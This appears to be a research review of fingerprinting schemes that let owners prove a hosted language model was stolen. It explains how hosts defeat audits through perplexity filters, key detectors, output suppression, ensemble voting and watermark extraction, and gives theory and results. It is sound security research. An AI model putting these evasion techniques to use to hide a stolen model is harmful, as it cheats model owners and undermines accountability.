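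A host that has seen one pair can block that string, but the judge won't send it again. The pair also doesn't reveal the encoder. Training the model to forget the pair seems to leave most of its ability to decode other strings intact, which would explain the 99.8 per cent result.

Xiong and colleagues report 100 per cent verification for iSeal on twelve models with up to 13 billion weights. iSeal also withstood storage at lower precision and fine-tuning on 10,000 random hexadecimal strings. Strings made with the wrong secret encoding key never triggered a fingerprint, even when the key was almost right. A chance match also seems very unlikely, because an unrelated model would have to reproduce a particular news item from a string of digits.

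The effect on utility varied. These are the average scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, before and after fingerprinting:

| Model | No fingerprints | iSeal | Instructional Fingerprinting | WLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 59% | 56% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama 2 13B | 60% | 59% | 49% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| Amber 7B | 54% | 53% | 50% | 48% |

iSeal did better than the older schemes everywhere, but nine points is a lot to lose on Mistral 7B. The older schemes' scores are all close to 50 per cent, which is what guessing would give on the many two-way questions in SuperGLUE. Their fingerprint training may have gone badly wrong in these experiments, in which case the comparison flatters iSeal.

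### What iSeal takes for granted

In the unlearning experiment, the host knows one pair. A host that goes through many audits, or trades pairs with others, will know more. Xiong and colleagues argue that a limited number of pairs won't expose the encoder, and they prove that changing any part of the text or the secret encoding key changes most of the encoded string. But their proof assumes a linear encoder, whose outputs are weighted sums of its inputs, and their main experiments use one too. Anyone with enough texts and their encodings could in principle work out those weights. One lawsuit wouldn't provide enough, and an owner could use a more complicated encoder. Such encoders also worked in their tests but tended to take longer to train.

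iSeal also needs an honest judge and an honest registration authority. They hold the encoder and the texts, so a leak from either would let a host compute every key. The judge has to query the service without the host realising who is asking. Everyone else must take the judge's word for the result, because publishing the encoder to prove it would give away all the remaining keys.

Cryptography might reduce the need for trust. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The proof system is still theoretical. Extracting the paper's fingerprint also requires the weights, because the fingerprint comes from the model's internal activity when it reads harmful and harmless requests. A similar proof could perhaps let an iSeal judge publish a verdict without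 publishing the encoder.

A host could get around all of this by looking at the incoming queries. iSeal makes the next key hard to predict, but a host could still recognise it on arrival, because every iSeal key is a string of hexadecimal digits. After one public dispute, every host would know what to look for. Russinovich and colleagues point out that general-purpose models do receive encoded strings and web addresses, so refusing all such queries would annoy some users, but the host could send those queries to another model instead. Xiong and colleagues describe attacks that involve retraining or compressing the model and altering its answers, but not filtering its queries.

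## Can a host recognise keys it has never seen?

A host can recognise a key it has never seen if the key looks more like other keys than like ordinary queries. iSeal's keys, for example, are hexadecimal strings, which are easy to recognise. For less obvious keys, the host can train a detector on examples to pick out likely keys among incoming queries.

The host has plenty of ordinary queries in its logs. It can get example keys from leaks, or make its own by running the owner's published method with different random choices. Some researchers assume the host can do this when they test fingerprints against informed hosts. Hu and colleagues' attackers made 300 keys of their own, as described earlier. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), which identifies a model by its internal calculations, tests an attacker that makes its own set of inputs. Retraining the model hid the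 fingerprint on those inputs, but the owner's private inputs still identified the model. In both cases the attacker used the examples to retrain the model, but they would work equally well for training a detector.

Leaked keys are better examples than keys the host makes itself if the owner has privately changed the published method. They can also reveal which method the owner used.

### Keys made of gibberish

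A host can catch the strangest keys without any examples. Nasery, Contente and colleagues measured the perplexity of each incoming query with a small language model (GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B) and refused any query whose perplexity was above a threshold. They chose the threshold using WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot.

Their main test used 128 keys from the RoFL scheme. RoFL starts with a random string of tokens and keeps replacing tokens until the model and some of its descendants give the chosen response. The search doesn't favour readable text, so the keys remain a jumble of scripts and word fragments. Their perplexities hardly overlapped with those of the WildChat queries. When Llama-3.2-1B measured perplexity, the filter stopped every key without lowering the model's benchmark scores. GPT-2 was a little worse, stopping about 90 per cent of the keys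 made for one of the larger models.

The filter also worked on MergePrint, another scheme with optimised keys, and on ProFLingo, even though its gibberish is only 32 tokens long.

There is a mathematical reason why perplexity works so well here. Suppose keys are strings of L tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of V tokens, so that each string has probability V⁻ᴸ. Suppose also that ordinary queries follow a language model p. The best possible test for telling the two apart compares the probabilities of the text x under each:

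log [p(x) / V⁻ᴸ] = L × (log V − log-perplexity of x)

For texts of the same length, ranking by this ratio is the same as ranking by perplexity, so no other filter can do better. But this argument depends on the keys being random strings, and it gives no reason to expect perplexity to pick out keys written in ordinary English.

### Keys in ordinary English

In practice it doesn't. The table shows average perplexities measured with Llama 3 Instruct. The figures for keys come from *KinGuard* (2026), a scheme that teaches the model a set of narratives and later checks what it has learned. Those for ordinary prompts come from *EverTracer* (2025), which used Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of instructions for training chatbots.

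| Text | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| ProFLingo keys | 11,249 |
| Instructional Fingerprinting keys | 1,048 |
| Ordinary prompts from Dolly | 166 |
| Chain and Hash keys | 86 |
| Ordinary prompts from Alpaca | 48 |
| KinGuard keys | 15 |

A threshold low enough to stop the Chain and Hash keys would also stop many ordinary prompts. *FPEdit* (2025) reports an average score of 43 for its own short phrases and only 26 for Dolly prompts. But the Dolly scores had a standard deviation of 113, so some ordinary prompts must score in the hundreds.

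These comparisons show only that natural keys don't look like gibberish. *DNF* (2026), *CTCC* and *ForgetMark* also use average perplexity to judge how well their keys blend in, but a key with normal perplexity can still be an odd thing to ask. A key can also stand out because its perplexity is unusually low. This might be true of KinGuard's keys, which score well below both sets of ordinary prompts.

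Perinucleus keys are more visibly unusual because they stop after 16 tokens, often in the middle of a sentence. One key from the original experiments by Nasery, Hayase and colleagues reads "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role". Few people type half a statement about proteins into a chatbot. A detector trained on such keys could learn to recognise short, bland, unfinished statements.

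An owner can remove that clue by using complete questions, as Nasery, Contente and colleagues did in a later test of Perinucleus. Complete questions can also be odd. For example, one of their Chain and Hash keys is a question about the primary function of a Bougainvillea's "thorny B-branch".

Ordinary users can also trigger short natural keys by accident. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) tested one set of natural-language fingerprints and found that a key at the end of a longer sentence triggered the response about 60 per cent of the time. A host that looked through its logs for strange answers could find such keys without a detector.

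No one appears to have published a test of a detector trained on leaked natural keys. Nasery, Contente and colleagues used their input filter only against gibberish keys, and defeated the schemes that use natural keys by altering the model's answers.

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest experiment, in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*. Their keys are multiple-choice questions with an added string of optimised tokens, which makes the model choose an answer it would otherwise reject. To make the keys look more natural, they scattered the added tokens over four or eight places in the question, which lowered their perplexity. They then gave a host half the keys and let it train the model against them. The leaked keys eventually stopped working, but at least 70 per cent of the others still worked when the tokens were in four places, and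 at least 80 per cent when they were in eight.

Wu and colleagues didn't train a detector on the leaked half of the keys, but there are signs that one might have worked. Every key ends with the same instruction to answer with a single capital letter. When they plotted the model's internal representations of the keys, the original keys formed one tight cluster and the scattered versions formed several smaller ones. A detector could use these clusters if ordinary questions fall outside them.

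### A test on image classifiers

*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough study of detectors for fresh keys, covers image classifiers, which assign each picture a label such as "stop sign". In the study, a classifier's owner has hired another company to run it and wants to know whether that company has tampered with it. The owner sends pictures that are likely to get a different label if anyone has changed the model, and compares the labels with those from the original.

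A dishonest host can keep a copy of the original model and use it to answer any test picture it recognises, while answering all other queries with the tampered version. The owner wants pictures for which tampering changes the model's output strongly, because then a few are enough. Hoque and colleagues prove that this sensitivity also makes the pictures easier to recognise.

Let s(x) be the probability that picture x changes its label when someone tampers with the model in a randomly chosen way. The excess sensitivity of the keys is

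Δ = (average of s(x) over keys) − (average of s(x) over ordinary pictures)

The theorem compares Δ with the total variation distance, TV, between keys and ordinary pictures. To find TV, take any set of pictures and compare the share of keys that fall in it with the share of ordinary pictures that do. TV is the largest difference that any set can give. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The theorem is

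TV ≥ |Δ|

The proof starts from the fact that, for any t between 0 and 1, the share of keys with s(x) ≥ t differs from the share of ordinary pictures with s(x) ≥ t by at most TV. Because s(x) lies between 0 and 1, its average equals the share of pictures with s(x) ≥ t, averaged over all t from 0 to 1. So Δ is an average of differences that are each at most TV in size, and it can't be larger than TV.

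This gives a lower bound on the best detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of keys that it catches and the share of ordinary pictures that it lets through. Random guessing gives 50 per cent. The best detector flags the set of pictures for which the share of keys flagged exceeds the share of ordinary pictures flagged by the most, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, which is at least (1 + |Δ|)/2.

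Hoque and colleagues estimated Δ for five published schemes. They used three types of classifier and three image datasets, and made 30 tampered models for each of the nine combinations. The tampering ranged from hidden backdoors to ordinary compression.

| Scheme | Which pictures it uses as keys | Excess sensitivity | Lowest possible accuracy of the best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBSF | Those near a point where several labels meet | 0.387 | 69.3% |
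| SDBF | Those near a steep boundary between labels | 0.423 | 71.1% |
| SSF | Those most affected by small changes to the model's last layer | 0.059 | 52.9% |
| PublicCheck | Those that a generative model has altered until the label changes | 0.223 | 61.1% |
| MiSentry | Those on which the original and altered models disagree most | 0.137 | 56.9% |

A host could reach this floor without seeing any of the owner's keys by making its own tampered model and flagging every picture on which that model and the original disagree. With SDBF, this would catch 49 per cent of the keys and wrongly flag 7 per cent of ordinary pictures.

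### How well the detectors worked

Hoque and colleagues then built much better detectors, which use the model's confidence in its answer and how unusual its internal activity is compared with its activity on ordinary pictures. They trained the detectors on keys they had generated themselves and tested them on keys from separate runs, so the host in this experiment knows no real keys.

The table gives the share of keys caught when the host knows which scheme the owner uses, when it doesn't know but has trained on all five schemes, and when it has trained only on the other four. The final column gives the number of keys an owner would have to send to a host that knows the scheme to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing ten changed labels.

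| Scheme | Scheme known | Unknown, but in the training | Unknown and not in the training | Keys needed after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBSF | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 96,400 |
| SDBF | 100% | 100% | 100% | at least 708,000 |
| SSF | 99.8% | 100% | 98.0% | 151,400 |
| PublicCheck | 98.1% | 98.7% | 54.4% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 96.1% | 90.8% | 65.7% | 2,589 |

When the host knew the scheme, the detectors wrongly flagged between 0 and 4.8 per cent of ordinary pictures, depending on the scheme. When it didn't, they wrongly flagged between 3 and 4 per cent on average.

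The four schemes with a measurable result need between 2,589 and 151,400 keys. For SDBF there is only a lower bound, because no changed label got past the filter. An owner who sent ordinary pictures instead would need only 221, because each has about a 7 per cent chance of changing its label and the host rarely filters it out.

The calculation behind these figures is simple. If the filter catches a share d of the keys, and a key changes its label with probability S, then each key exposes the tampering with probability

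p = (1 − d) × S

provided that the two are independent. The number of changed labels among n keys then follows a binomial distribution. For MiSentry, S is 20.8 per cent, so without a filter the owner would need about 48 keys on average to see ten changes. With the filter, the formula gives a p of 0.82 per cent. The measured value was even lower, at 0.61 per cent, because the filter was more likely to catch the most sensitive keys. The average rises to 1,651 keys.

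The owner keeps an advantage if the host prepares for the wrong scheme. A detector trained only on MiSentry caught 25 per cent of PublicCheck's keys. The owner would then need 66 of those keys, far fewer than the 221 ordinary pictures.

A small Δ is little evidence that keys will escape detection. SSF's keys are hardly more sensitive than ordinary pictures, yet the detectors caught nearly all of them. Hoque and colleagues think the detectors mostly pick up effects of how the schemes generate their pictures, not sensitivity itself.

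They also tried to hide the keys better by narrowing the normal range within which MiSentry already keeps the model's uncertainty about each key. On one combination of classifier and pictures, this cut the share of keys caught from 95.0 to 72.4 per cent, but the share of labels that changed also fell, from 26.8 to 17.6 per cent.

Their own new scheme, MAZE, also makes the model's internal activity look normal. Its keys were harder to spot, but a detector built for MAZE still caught 60.5 per cent of them. That figure understates the detector's success, because MAZE had failed to alter about a quarter of the pictures and sent them unchanged. The detector caught 76.4 per cent of the altered ones. Their labels changed only 7.19 per cent of the time, about as often as those of ordinary pictures, so they had lost almost all their advantage as keys, and the owner would need 216 of them even without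 a filter.

### What carries over to language models

The theorem also applies here, because its proof doesn't require the inputs to be pictures or s(x) to measure tampering. For any score between 0 and 1, the distance between keys and ordinary queries is at least the difference between their average scores. For example, the score could be 1 for queries above a perplexity threshold and 0 for all others. RoFL's keys would then average close to 1 and ordinary queries close to 0, so the distance would be close to 1.

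An owner who wants to recognise a stolen model needs fingerprints that survive changes to it, so the answers to the keys should change less under tampering than those in Hoque and colleagues' study. Lower sensitivity doesn't necessarily hide the keys, because the theorem uses the absolute value of Δ. Suppose further training changes the first word of the answer to 30 per cent of ordinary queries but only 5 per cent of keys. The distance is then at least 0.25, and the best detector has a balanced accuracy of at least 62.5 per cent.

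The detection rates probably don't apply to keys in plain English. IBSF, SDBF and SSF adjust a picture's pixels step by step to produce an intended effect, much as RoFL adjusts its tokens, and both processes leave traces. PublicCheck may be a closer comparison, because it makes its keys with a generative model, as Perinucleus does. The detectors still caught 98.1 per cent of PublicCheck's keys when the host knew the scheme, but only 54.4 per cent when the detectors had trained on other schemes.

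If natural keys behave similarly, an owner would gain a lot by keeping the exact recipe private or by using several recipes. A leak of some keys would then also endanger others, since the host could use the leaked keys to work out the recipe. A researcher could test this by training a detector on a few hundred Perinucleus keys and trying it on new ones mixed with WildChat queries, then repeating the test with keys from a different recipe.

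Owners of language models also have one disadvantage, which is that they have to use keys. An owner checking an image model for tampering can send 221 ordinary pictures instead of special keys, but an ordinary question won't reveal a fingerprint inserted in a language model. Each key that the filter catches is wasted.

An owner could try to defeat input filters by choosing keys at random from real users' queries. A key's wording would then not distinguish it from any other query. But the host has the model, which was trained on those queries and may answer them with unusual confidence. Users who send those queries would also get strange answers, which is one way natural keys reduce the model's utility.

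### What false alarms cost the host

Balanced accuracy gives keys and ordinary queries equal weight, but a real service receives very few keys. Suppose a service gets a million queries a day, ten of which are keys. If a filter catches all ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it will flag about 10,000 ordinary queries, and only about one flagged query in a thousand will be a key.

If the host refuses all flagged queries, it turns away 10,000 legitimate ones a day. If its model would have answered 80 per cent of those correctly, users lose 8,000 correct answers a day.

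The host can reduce this loss by sending flagged queries to a cheaper model. If that model answers 60 per cent of them correctly, users lose only 2,000 correct answers a day, and the service's overall accuracy falls from 80 to 79.8 per cent. The host could use a looser filter, which catches more keys, and flag 4 per cent of ordinary queries while losing only as many correct answers as it would by refusing 1 per cent. In Hoque and colleagues' setting, users lose nothing from false alarms, because the alternative answer comes from the original model.

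For some users, the loss can be larger than these averages. For example, if the filter looks for encoded strings, programmers will get most of the worse answers.

The host needs a better filter to defeat an audit that requires fewer matches. Suppose the filter catches half of all fresh keys, and each key that gets through works 90 per cent of the time. An audit that requires eight matches out of ten then succeeds only about 3 per cent of the time, while one that requires two succeeds 98 per cent of the time. If the filter catches 90 per cent of the keys, the two-match audit succeeds only 23 per cent of the time.

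Besides the text of a query, the host may be able to use its timing and the history of the account that sent it. Hoque and colleagues' detectors did not use either. A new account that asks ten unrelated questions and never returns might look suspicious even if every question is natural. The verifier can make this pattern harder to notice by spreading its keys over several accounts and mixing them with ordinary questions.

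## Can a host defeat the check without recognising the query?

A host can often defeat an audit without recognising any keys, by slightly changing every answer its model gives. The change must remove the expected response while leaving ordinary answers about as good as before.

Fingerprint training makes it easier to defeat the check without recognising the query, because it makes the model almost certain of its response. In the earlier example, "Rhubarb" had a probability of 0.95, but ordinary gardening advice rarely begins so predictably, since it could start with "Ferns", "Hostas" or "You". The host can read these probabilities while the model is writing. A nearly certain word where many would fit suggests a fingerprint, whatever the question was. Nasery, Contente and colleagues call this overconfidence. Researchers use the same effect to identify texts that a model memorised in training.

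Owners make the problem worse by checking for exact wording. If the owner expects "Rhubarb" and the service answers "Ferns", the check fails even though the fingerprint is still in the weights.

### How output suppression works

In the simplest form of output suppression, the host's software skips the most probable words at the start of an answer and picks a less probable one. Someone who asked for a birthday message won't notice, since there are many good ways to begin one, but someone who asked for the capital of France might notice.

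Blocking the suspected word usually defeats an owner who looks only at the start of the answer, but not one who looks further. Training on "Rhubarb" also makes close variants likely, such as "rhubarb" without the capital letter, so the host may block one and get another. The model may also give the response a few words later, as in "You could try rhubarb". A stronger version therefore blocks anything spelled like the suspected word throughout the opening of the answer. The strongest version drafts several different answers, looks for a word that appears in most of them, and makes that word less likely in the answer the user sees. This takes more compute. It can also spoil factual answers, because a correct fact appears in every draft too.

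The host can avoid most of the loss in utility by altering answers only when the model is suspiciously confident, as Nasery, Contente and colleagues found in their experiments. Some loss remains because models are also very confident about ordinary facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. TriviaQA, a benchmark that asks for short facts, was the most sensitive to how much of each answer the researchers altered.

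### Ten schemes under attack

Nasery, Contente and colleagues attacked ten published schemes. They used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 chat models with roughly one billion or eight billion weights, and tested sets of 16 or 128 fingerprints. They measured utility on four benchmarks, covering instruction-following, school maths, graduate-level science and trivia.

The headline attack success rate was 100 per cent for eight of the schemes, 94 per cent for EditMF and 65 per cent for domain-specific watermarks, which are discussed below. The perplexity filter described earlier defeated three of the eight (RoFL, ProFLingo and MergePrint). Output suppression defeated the other five and EditMF, and for these six the result depends on what the owner counts as a match. The table gives the rates under looser matching rules. It includes one scheme not yet described, ImF, which hides a coded message in a natural-looking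 answer about a sentence long.

| Scheme | Headline rate | Looser matching rule | Rate under that rule | Loss of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | keyword | 100% | under 5% |
| Perinucleus | 100% | anywhere in the answer | 100% | under 5% |
| ImF | 100% | anywhere in the answer | 100% | about 5% |
| Chain and Hash | 100% | anywhere in the answer | 95% | under 6% |
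| FPEdit | 100% | anywhere in the answer | about 90% | about 10% |
| EditMF | 94% | keyword, in reply to any of four paraphrases | about 95% on Qwen, 70% on Llama | very small |

The losses are relative, so a model that averaged 60 per cent on the benchmarks would average 57 after a 5 per cent loss.

Instructional Fingerprinting was surprisingly fragile. Even under the keyword rule, changing only the first word of each answer defeated about half the fingerprints on a small Llama model and almost 70 per cent on a larger Qwen model. This happened because the owner trains the model to answer other jumbled messages with an apology that begins with "I", so that they don't trigger the fingerprint. That training makes "I" the second most likely first word of the answer to a real key, and once the host forces that word, the model goes on to apologise.

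Chain and Hash was slightly more resistant because its training surrounds the questions with random tokens. This teaches the model to give the response from various positions, so when the host blocks the response at the start of the answer, the model sometimes gives it later. But the response's probability is still abnormally high there, so the host can usually detect it again.

EditMF lost all its fingerprints when the verifier asked each question once, but about 30 per cent survived on the Llama model when the verifier used four paraphrases. Its fingerprints are facts about invented novels, and they depend less on exact recitation than those of the other schemes. But asking four times also shows the host four versions of the key.

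These rates are limited as evidence. Apart from those for Chain and Hash, the figures in the table come from sets of 16 fingerprints. Even if none of the 16 works, the true share that survives could still be as high as 17 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, which would matter in an audit with hundreds of keys. The verifier also read only the first 24 tokens of a single answer to each query. Longer answers give the fingerprint response more chances to reappear, but they also make chance matches more likely. The experiments also left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, and many services now run such models.

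### Why owners can't simply train less

An owner could try to avoid overconfidence by stopping the fingerprint training earlier. This makes the response less conspicuous but also easier to lose.

Suppose the host's software always takes the most probable word. After full training, "Rhubarb" has a probability of 0.95 and "Ferns" 0.02, a lead of about 48 to one. The host then trains the model on its customers' documents, which accidentally shifts the odds tenfold in favour of "Ferns". "Rhubarb" still leads by nearly five to one. If the owner had stopped training when the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.2, the same shift would have erased the fingerprint by putting "Ferns" ahead by four to one.

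The Perinucleus experiments showed this effect. Nasery, Contente and colleagues conclude from them that an owner can't avoid this kind of detection without making the fingerprints easier to forget.

FPEdit may be a partial exception. Its direct edits to the weights give the response a lower probability than fine-tuning does. Suppressing its fingerprints reduced the model's utility about twice as much as suppressing most of the others. But this evaluation didn't test how well FPEdit's fingerprints survive further training, so it can't show whether FPEdit avoids the tradeoff.

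### Outvoting the fingerprinted model

Confidence is one sign of a fingerprint, and another is that no other model gives the same answer. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies a host that runs several different models together and lets their outputs override one another. The host needs no keys to do this, and many services already combine models this way to get better answers.

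Simply averaging the models' probabilities doesn't reliably suppress the fingerprint. Suppose the fingerprinted model gives "Rhubarb" a probability of 0.95 and "Ferns" 0.02, while two other models each give "Ferns" 0.5 and "Rhubarb" almost zero. The averages are about 0.32 for "Rhubarb" and 0.34 for "Ferns", so the fingerprint response is narrowly less likely. If the other two models give "Ferns" only 0.4, its average falls to 0.27 and "Rhubarb" becomes the more likely response. When Fu and colleagues tested an existing method that averages in this way, the share of fingerprints it stopped ranged from none to all, depending on the models and the scheme.

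Their token filter attack removes the odd word before averaging. At each step, every model lists its most likely next words, and the host generally keeps only those that appear on at least two lists. "Rhubarb" appears on only one list, so the host removes it.

The sentence verification attack works on whole answers. Each model generates one, then computes the perplexity of the other models' answers and votes for the one with the lowest. Fingerprint responses tend to have high perplexity under models that never learned them, so they are seldom selected.

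Fu and colleagues tested both attacks on groups of three models, each with fingerprints from a different scheme. They treated one model in each group as stolen. The table gives the average share of that model's fingerprints that each attack stopped, over six choices of stolen model.

| Scheme | Token filter | Sentence verification |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 98% |
| Chain and Hash | 100% | 100% |
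| ImF | 100% | 78% |

ImF's answers read like ordinary text, which makes them harder to remove by voting. On Llama 2 7B, sentence verification stopped only half of them, so an owner who needed two matches out of ten would still have caught that host. Sentence verification also did worse when all three models used the same scheme with different keys, but the token filter remained effective. The token filter still stopped at least 90 per cent of each model's fingerprints when three owners audited the same service.

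Groups using the token filter kept their utility, scoring at least as high as their best member on six benchmarks. But Fu and colleagues picked the helper models for their high scores, and some of the stolen models, such as Llama 2 7B, were older and weaker than the helpers. A host that already had the helpers would have had little reason to steal those models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also averaged only 25 per cent when fingerprinted with ImF, against 58 per cent with either of the other schemes, so combining it with two stronger models was bound to improve on its score.

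Owners care most about the case where the stolen model is much better than the host's other models. Fu and colleagues report that weaker helpers then have very little influence under sentence verification, so the host keeps most of the stolen model's quality but can't improve on it. The token filter might do worse here, because keeping only words on which two models agree could discard words that only the best model gets right. The host must also pay to run three models instead of one.

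The tests used only ten fingerprints per model and didn't include Perinucleus, which might resist the token filter better. Perinucleus responses are uncommon but sensible, so another good model may well have the same word on its list. The results for ImF hint at this. When Fu and colleagues made the lists longer, the filter's success rate on one ImF model fell from 100 to 90 per cent, because the other models' lists then included more of its words.

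### Accepting near matches

If exact matching is the weakness, the owner can accept answers that are close enough. Nasery and Oh (2025) propose this in *Towards Secure Model Sharing with Approximate Fingerprints*, for a host that alters every answer and knows no keys. They report that such a host can defeat every scheme that existed at the time by changing how its software picks words. In their scheme, the model memorises the response only approximately, and the owner checks for an approximate match. They report that their versions withstand these attacks, but the scheme wasn't among the ten that Nasery, Contente and colleagues attacked later that year.

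Accepting near matches brings back the problem of chance matches. For example, the expected response for one ImF fingerprint is "Journals discussed 2014–2015 environmental issues, fossil fuels, bleaching, and anonymity." Under suppression, the model wrote "Global environmental issues 2014–2015: fossil fuels, bleaching, and anonymity." A lenient owner might count that as a match, but the key is a request for a ten-word summary that mentions fossil fuels, bleaching and anonymity, so almost any competent model would write something similar.

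Nasery, Contente and colleagues tried a fairly strict near match on ImF, requiring a word-overlap score above 0.9. The host still defeated all the fingerprints, with a utility loss of less than 10 per cent. An owner could lower the threshold, but would then have to measure how often unrelated models pass.

### Watermarks as fingerprints

A watermark avoids the dilemma over confidence by spreading the evidence over many words, so no single word needs to stand out. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) train a model to watermark its answers in one domain, such as French, and to answer everything else as before. Any French question then works as a key, so the owner never runs out of keys.

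The watermark is the green-and-red kind described earlier, in which a secret rule uses the preceding token to decide which tokens are green. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, an unmarked text should contain about that share of green tokens. For a text of T tokens with a green share of g, the test statistic is roughly

z = (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)/T)

A larger z is stronger evidence of the watermark. The owner joins all the answers from an audit into one long text before calculating z, so even a weak watermark can be detected if there is enough text. With γ at 0.25, a 200-token answer that is 30 per cent green has a z of 1.6, which an unmarked text would reach about one time in twenty. Ten such answers together have a z of 5.2, which unmarked text would reach by chance in about one in eight million audits.

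Gloaguen and colleagues used 1,000 questions per audit, costing about $0.20. They fingerprinted three models with between one and eight billion weights and detected the watermark every time, including after fine-tuning, compression and paraphrasing. They also tried five attacks aimed at their own scheme: retraining the model on French conversations in two different ways, telling it to answer only in English, starting its answers for it in English, and passing its answers through a paraphraser built to remove such watermarks. The paraphraser greatly weakened the signal, but about 50 questions were still enough to detect it.

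In the same tests, Perinucleus failed after 17 of 18 rounds of fine-tuning, far worse than its designers found. Gloaguen and colleagues had adapted it to chat models by training it to give long replies, and they counted only exact matches. An audit needed about 400 matches out of 1,024, and one different word in a long reply could spoil a match. The result is therefore better evidence against exact matching than against Perinucleus.

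The watermark reduces quality inside its domain. Scores on a French benchmark fell by only one to three points, but when another language model rated the French answers out of ten, the average fell from 6.9 to 4.8 for the largest model and from 5.1 to 3.2 for the smallest. One of the smallest model's answers about a dripping tap mixes English into the French, recommending "un little tube PVC". Owners can use a weaker watermark, which does less damage but takes more questions to detect.

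### How watermarks leak

None of the five attacks tried to learn the secret rule itself. Nasery, Contente and colleagues tried this on an earlier version of the scheme, called domain-specific watermarks, using a small Llama model trained to watermark its answers about health. They had the model write freely from a single common English word. The watermark had leaked beyond health, and close to 35 per cent of the texts passed a test for it that only 1 per cent of unmarked texts should pass.

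The host can use such texts to work out which words the watermark favours after common words such as "and", by comparing the model's probabilities with those of a different model that splits text into the same tokens. It can then make the favoured words less likely. This stopped 65 per cent of individual answers from passing the test and reduced utility by about 8 per cent. The median probability that an unmarked text would look as suspicious rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 0.05.

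That isn't enough to escape detection if the owner combines the answers. A median of 0.05 nearly matches the example above, where ten answers together left a chance of one in eight million. Real answers vary more than that, but the host would have to remove far more of the signal to pass an audit of 1,000 questions. Nasery, Contente and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could combine queries, and consider this scheme more secure than those that rely on memorised responses. Neither team reports a test in which the host learns the rule and the owner combines hundreds of answers.

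Gloaguen and colleagues, by contrast, watermarked a Qwen model on maths and detected no leak when they asked it 1,000 questions each about programming, medicine and general subjects. Both results may be right, because the teams used different models, domains and prompts. Gloaguen and colleagues asked ordinary questions, while the other team had the model generate text from a single word. The training meant to keep the watermark out of other subjects may not have covered that kind of text as well. A host can use whichever prompts leak the watermark most.

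The domain is also a secret, and it is easily exposed. A host that discovers the domain is French can refuse French queries or send them to another model. Gloaguen and colleagues say this would do the host a lot of harm, which is true of a general service with many French users but not of one whose customers nearly all write in English. A thousand French queries might also reveal the domain to a host that rarely gets any.

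Memorised fingerprints can leak in a similar way. Nasery, Contente and colleagues found that, when writing freely, a model with 4,096 Perinucleus fingerprints used some of the response words far more often than a model without fingerprints. A host could add those words to the ones it suppresses.

### Testing for a missing answer

Suppression removes something from the answer, so an owner might do better to test for something already missing. *ForgetMark*, the unlearning scheme mentioned earlier, does this. GPT-4 proposes several hundred questions about obscure facts. The owner keeps the 100 that the model answers most confidently and consistently, then trains the model to make those answers extremely unlikely. When the auditor can see only text, a reply counts as a match if it shares almost no words with the original answer.

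A host that suppresses likely words would only push its replies further from the original answers, which helps the owner. To escape detection, it has to restore the missing knowledge, and ordinary training does some of that unintentionally. All the fingerprints in a Mistral model worked at first, but after 1,000 steps of further training on general conversations, 82 per cent still worked in the text-only test, and after 20,000 only 18 per cent did. Blending the model equally with another removed none of the fingerprints, whereas it removed all of those made by Chain and Hash.

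With 100 questions, average utility over 18 tasks fell slightly, from 64.0 to 63.1 per cent, but with 200 it fell to 59.3 per cent.

False accusations are a bigger worry here than with other schemes because a service can fail to give a particular answer for many innocent reasons. It might refuse the question, reply in another language or run a model that never knew the fact. The designers set their thresholds so that the other models they tried produced almost no false matches, but this does little to protect a service that behaves unusually. An owner would need to check whether the service answers normally when asked similar questions that the model was not trained to forget.

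The designers tested the scheme against merging and further training, but not against a host that knows how it works. Without knowing which questions the owner had chosen, such a host could send questions about obscure facts to another model or a search engine, or retrain its own model on many of them.

### Looking inside the model

A host cannot hide a model by changing its answers if the owner can inspect the weights, for instance under a court order. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares two models' attention, the internal weighting that determines which earlier words affect the next one, over pairs of test inputs. A host can train the model to look different on any test inputs it knows.

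In a small trial on two related Gemma 2 models, the host knew 12 of 60 pairs and trained against them. The training mostly affected those 12. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, their score fell to 0.74, while the score stayed at 0.97 on the other 48 and 0.99 on a fresh set of 60. The trial covered only these two models and a short, fixed amount of training, so a more determined host might do better.

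## How many fingerprints can a model hold without losing quality?

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, and its benchmark scores fell only slightly. This appears to be the largest number anyone has put into a language model. Two other teams have since tried 1,024 fingerprints of the same type in other models and found them much more fragile. The number a model can hold therefore depends on what the owner expects the fingerprints to survive.

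### Why natural keys do more harm

Keys in plain English are harder to filter out than gibberish but harm the model more. To measure this harm, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues had a Llama model write keys at different temperatures. Temperature controls how often the model picks unlikely words, so a low temperature gives plain English and an extremely high one gives random tokens. The researchers put 1,024 keys of each kind into Llama-3.1-8B, paired each key with a random token from the whole vocabulary, and measured the model's utility.

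Garbled English, which lies between the two, did even more harm than plain English. Cheng and colleagues suggest making some keys slightly unusual so that more of them fit, but these results suggest that such keys harm the model more. They are also easier for the host to spot.

Plain-English keys with random responses do work in small numbers. Utility began to drop when the model held more than about 256 of them.

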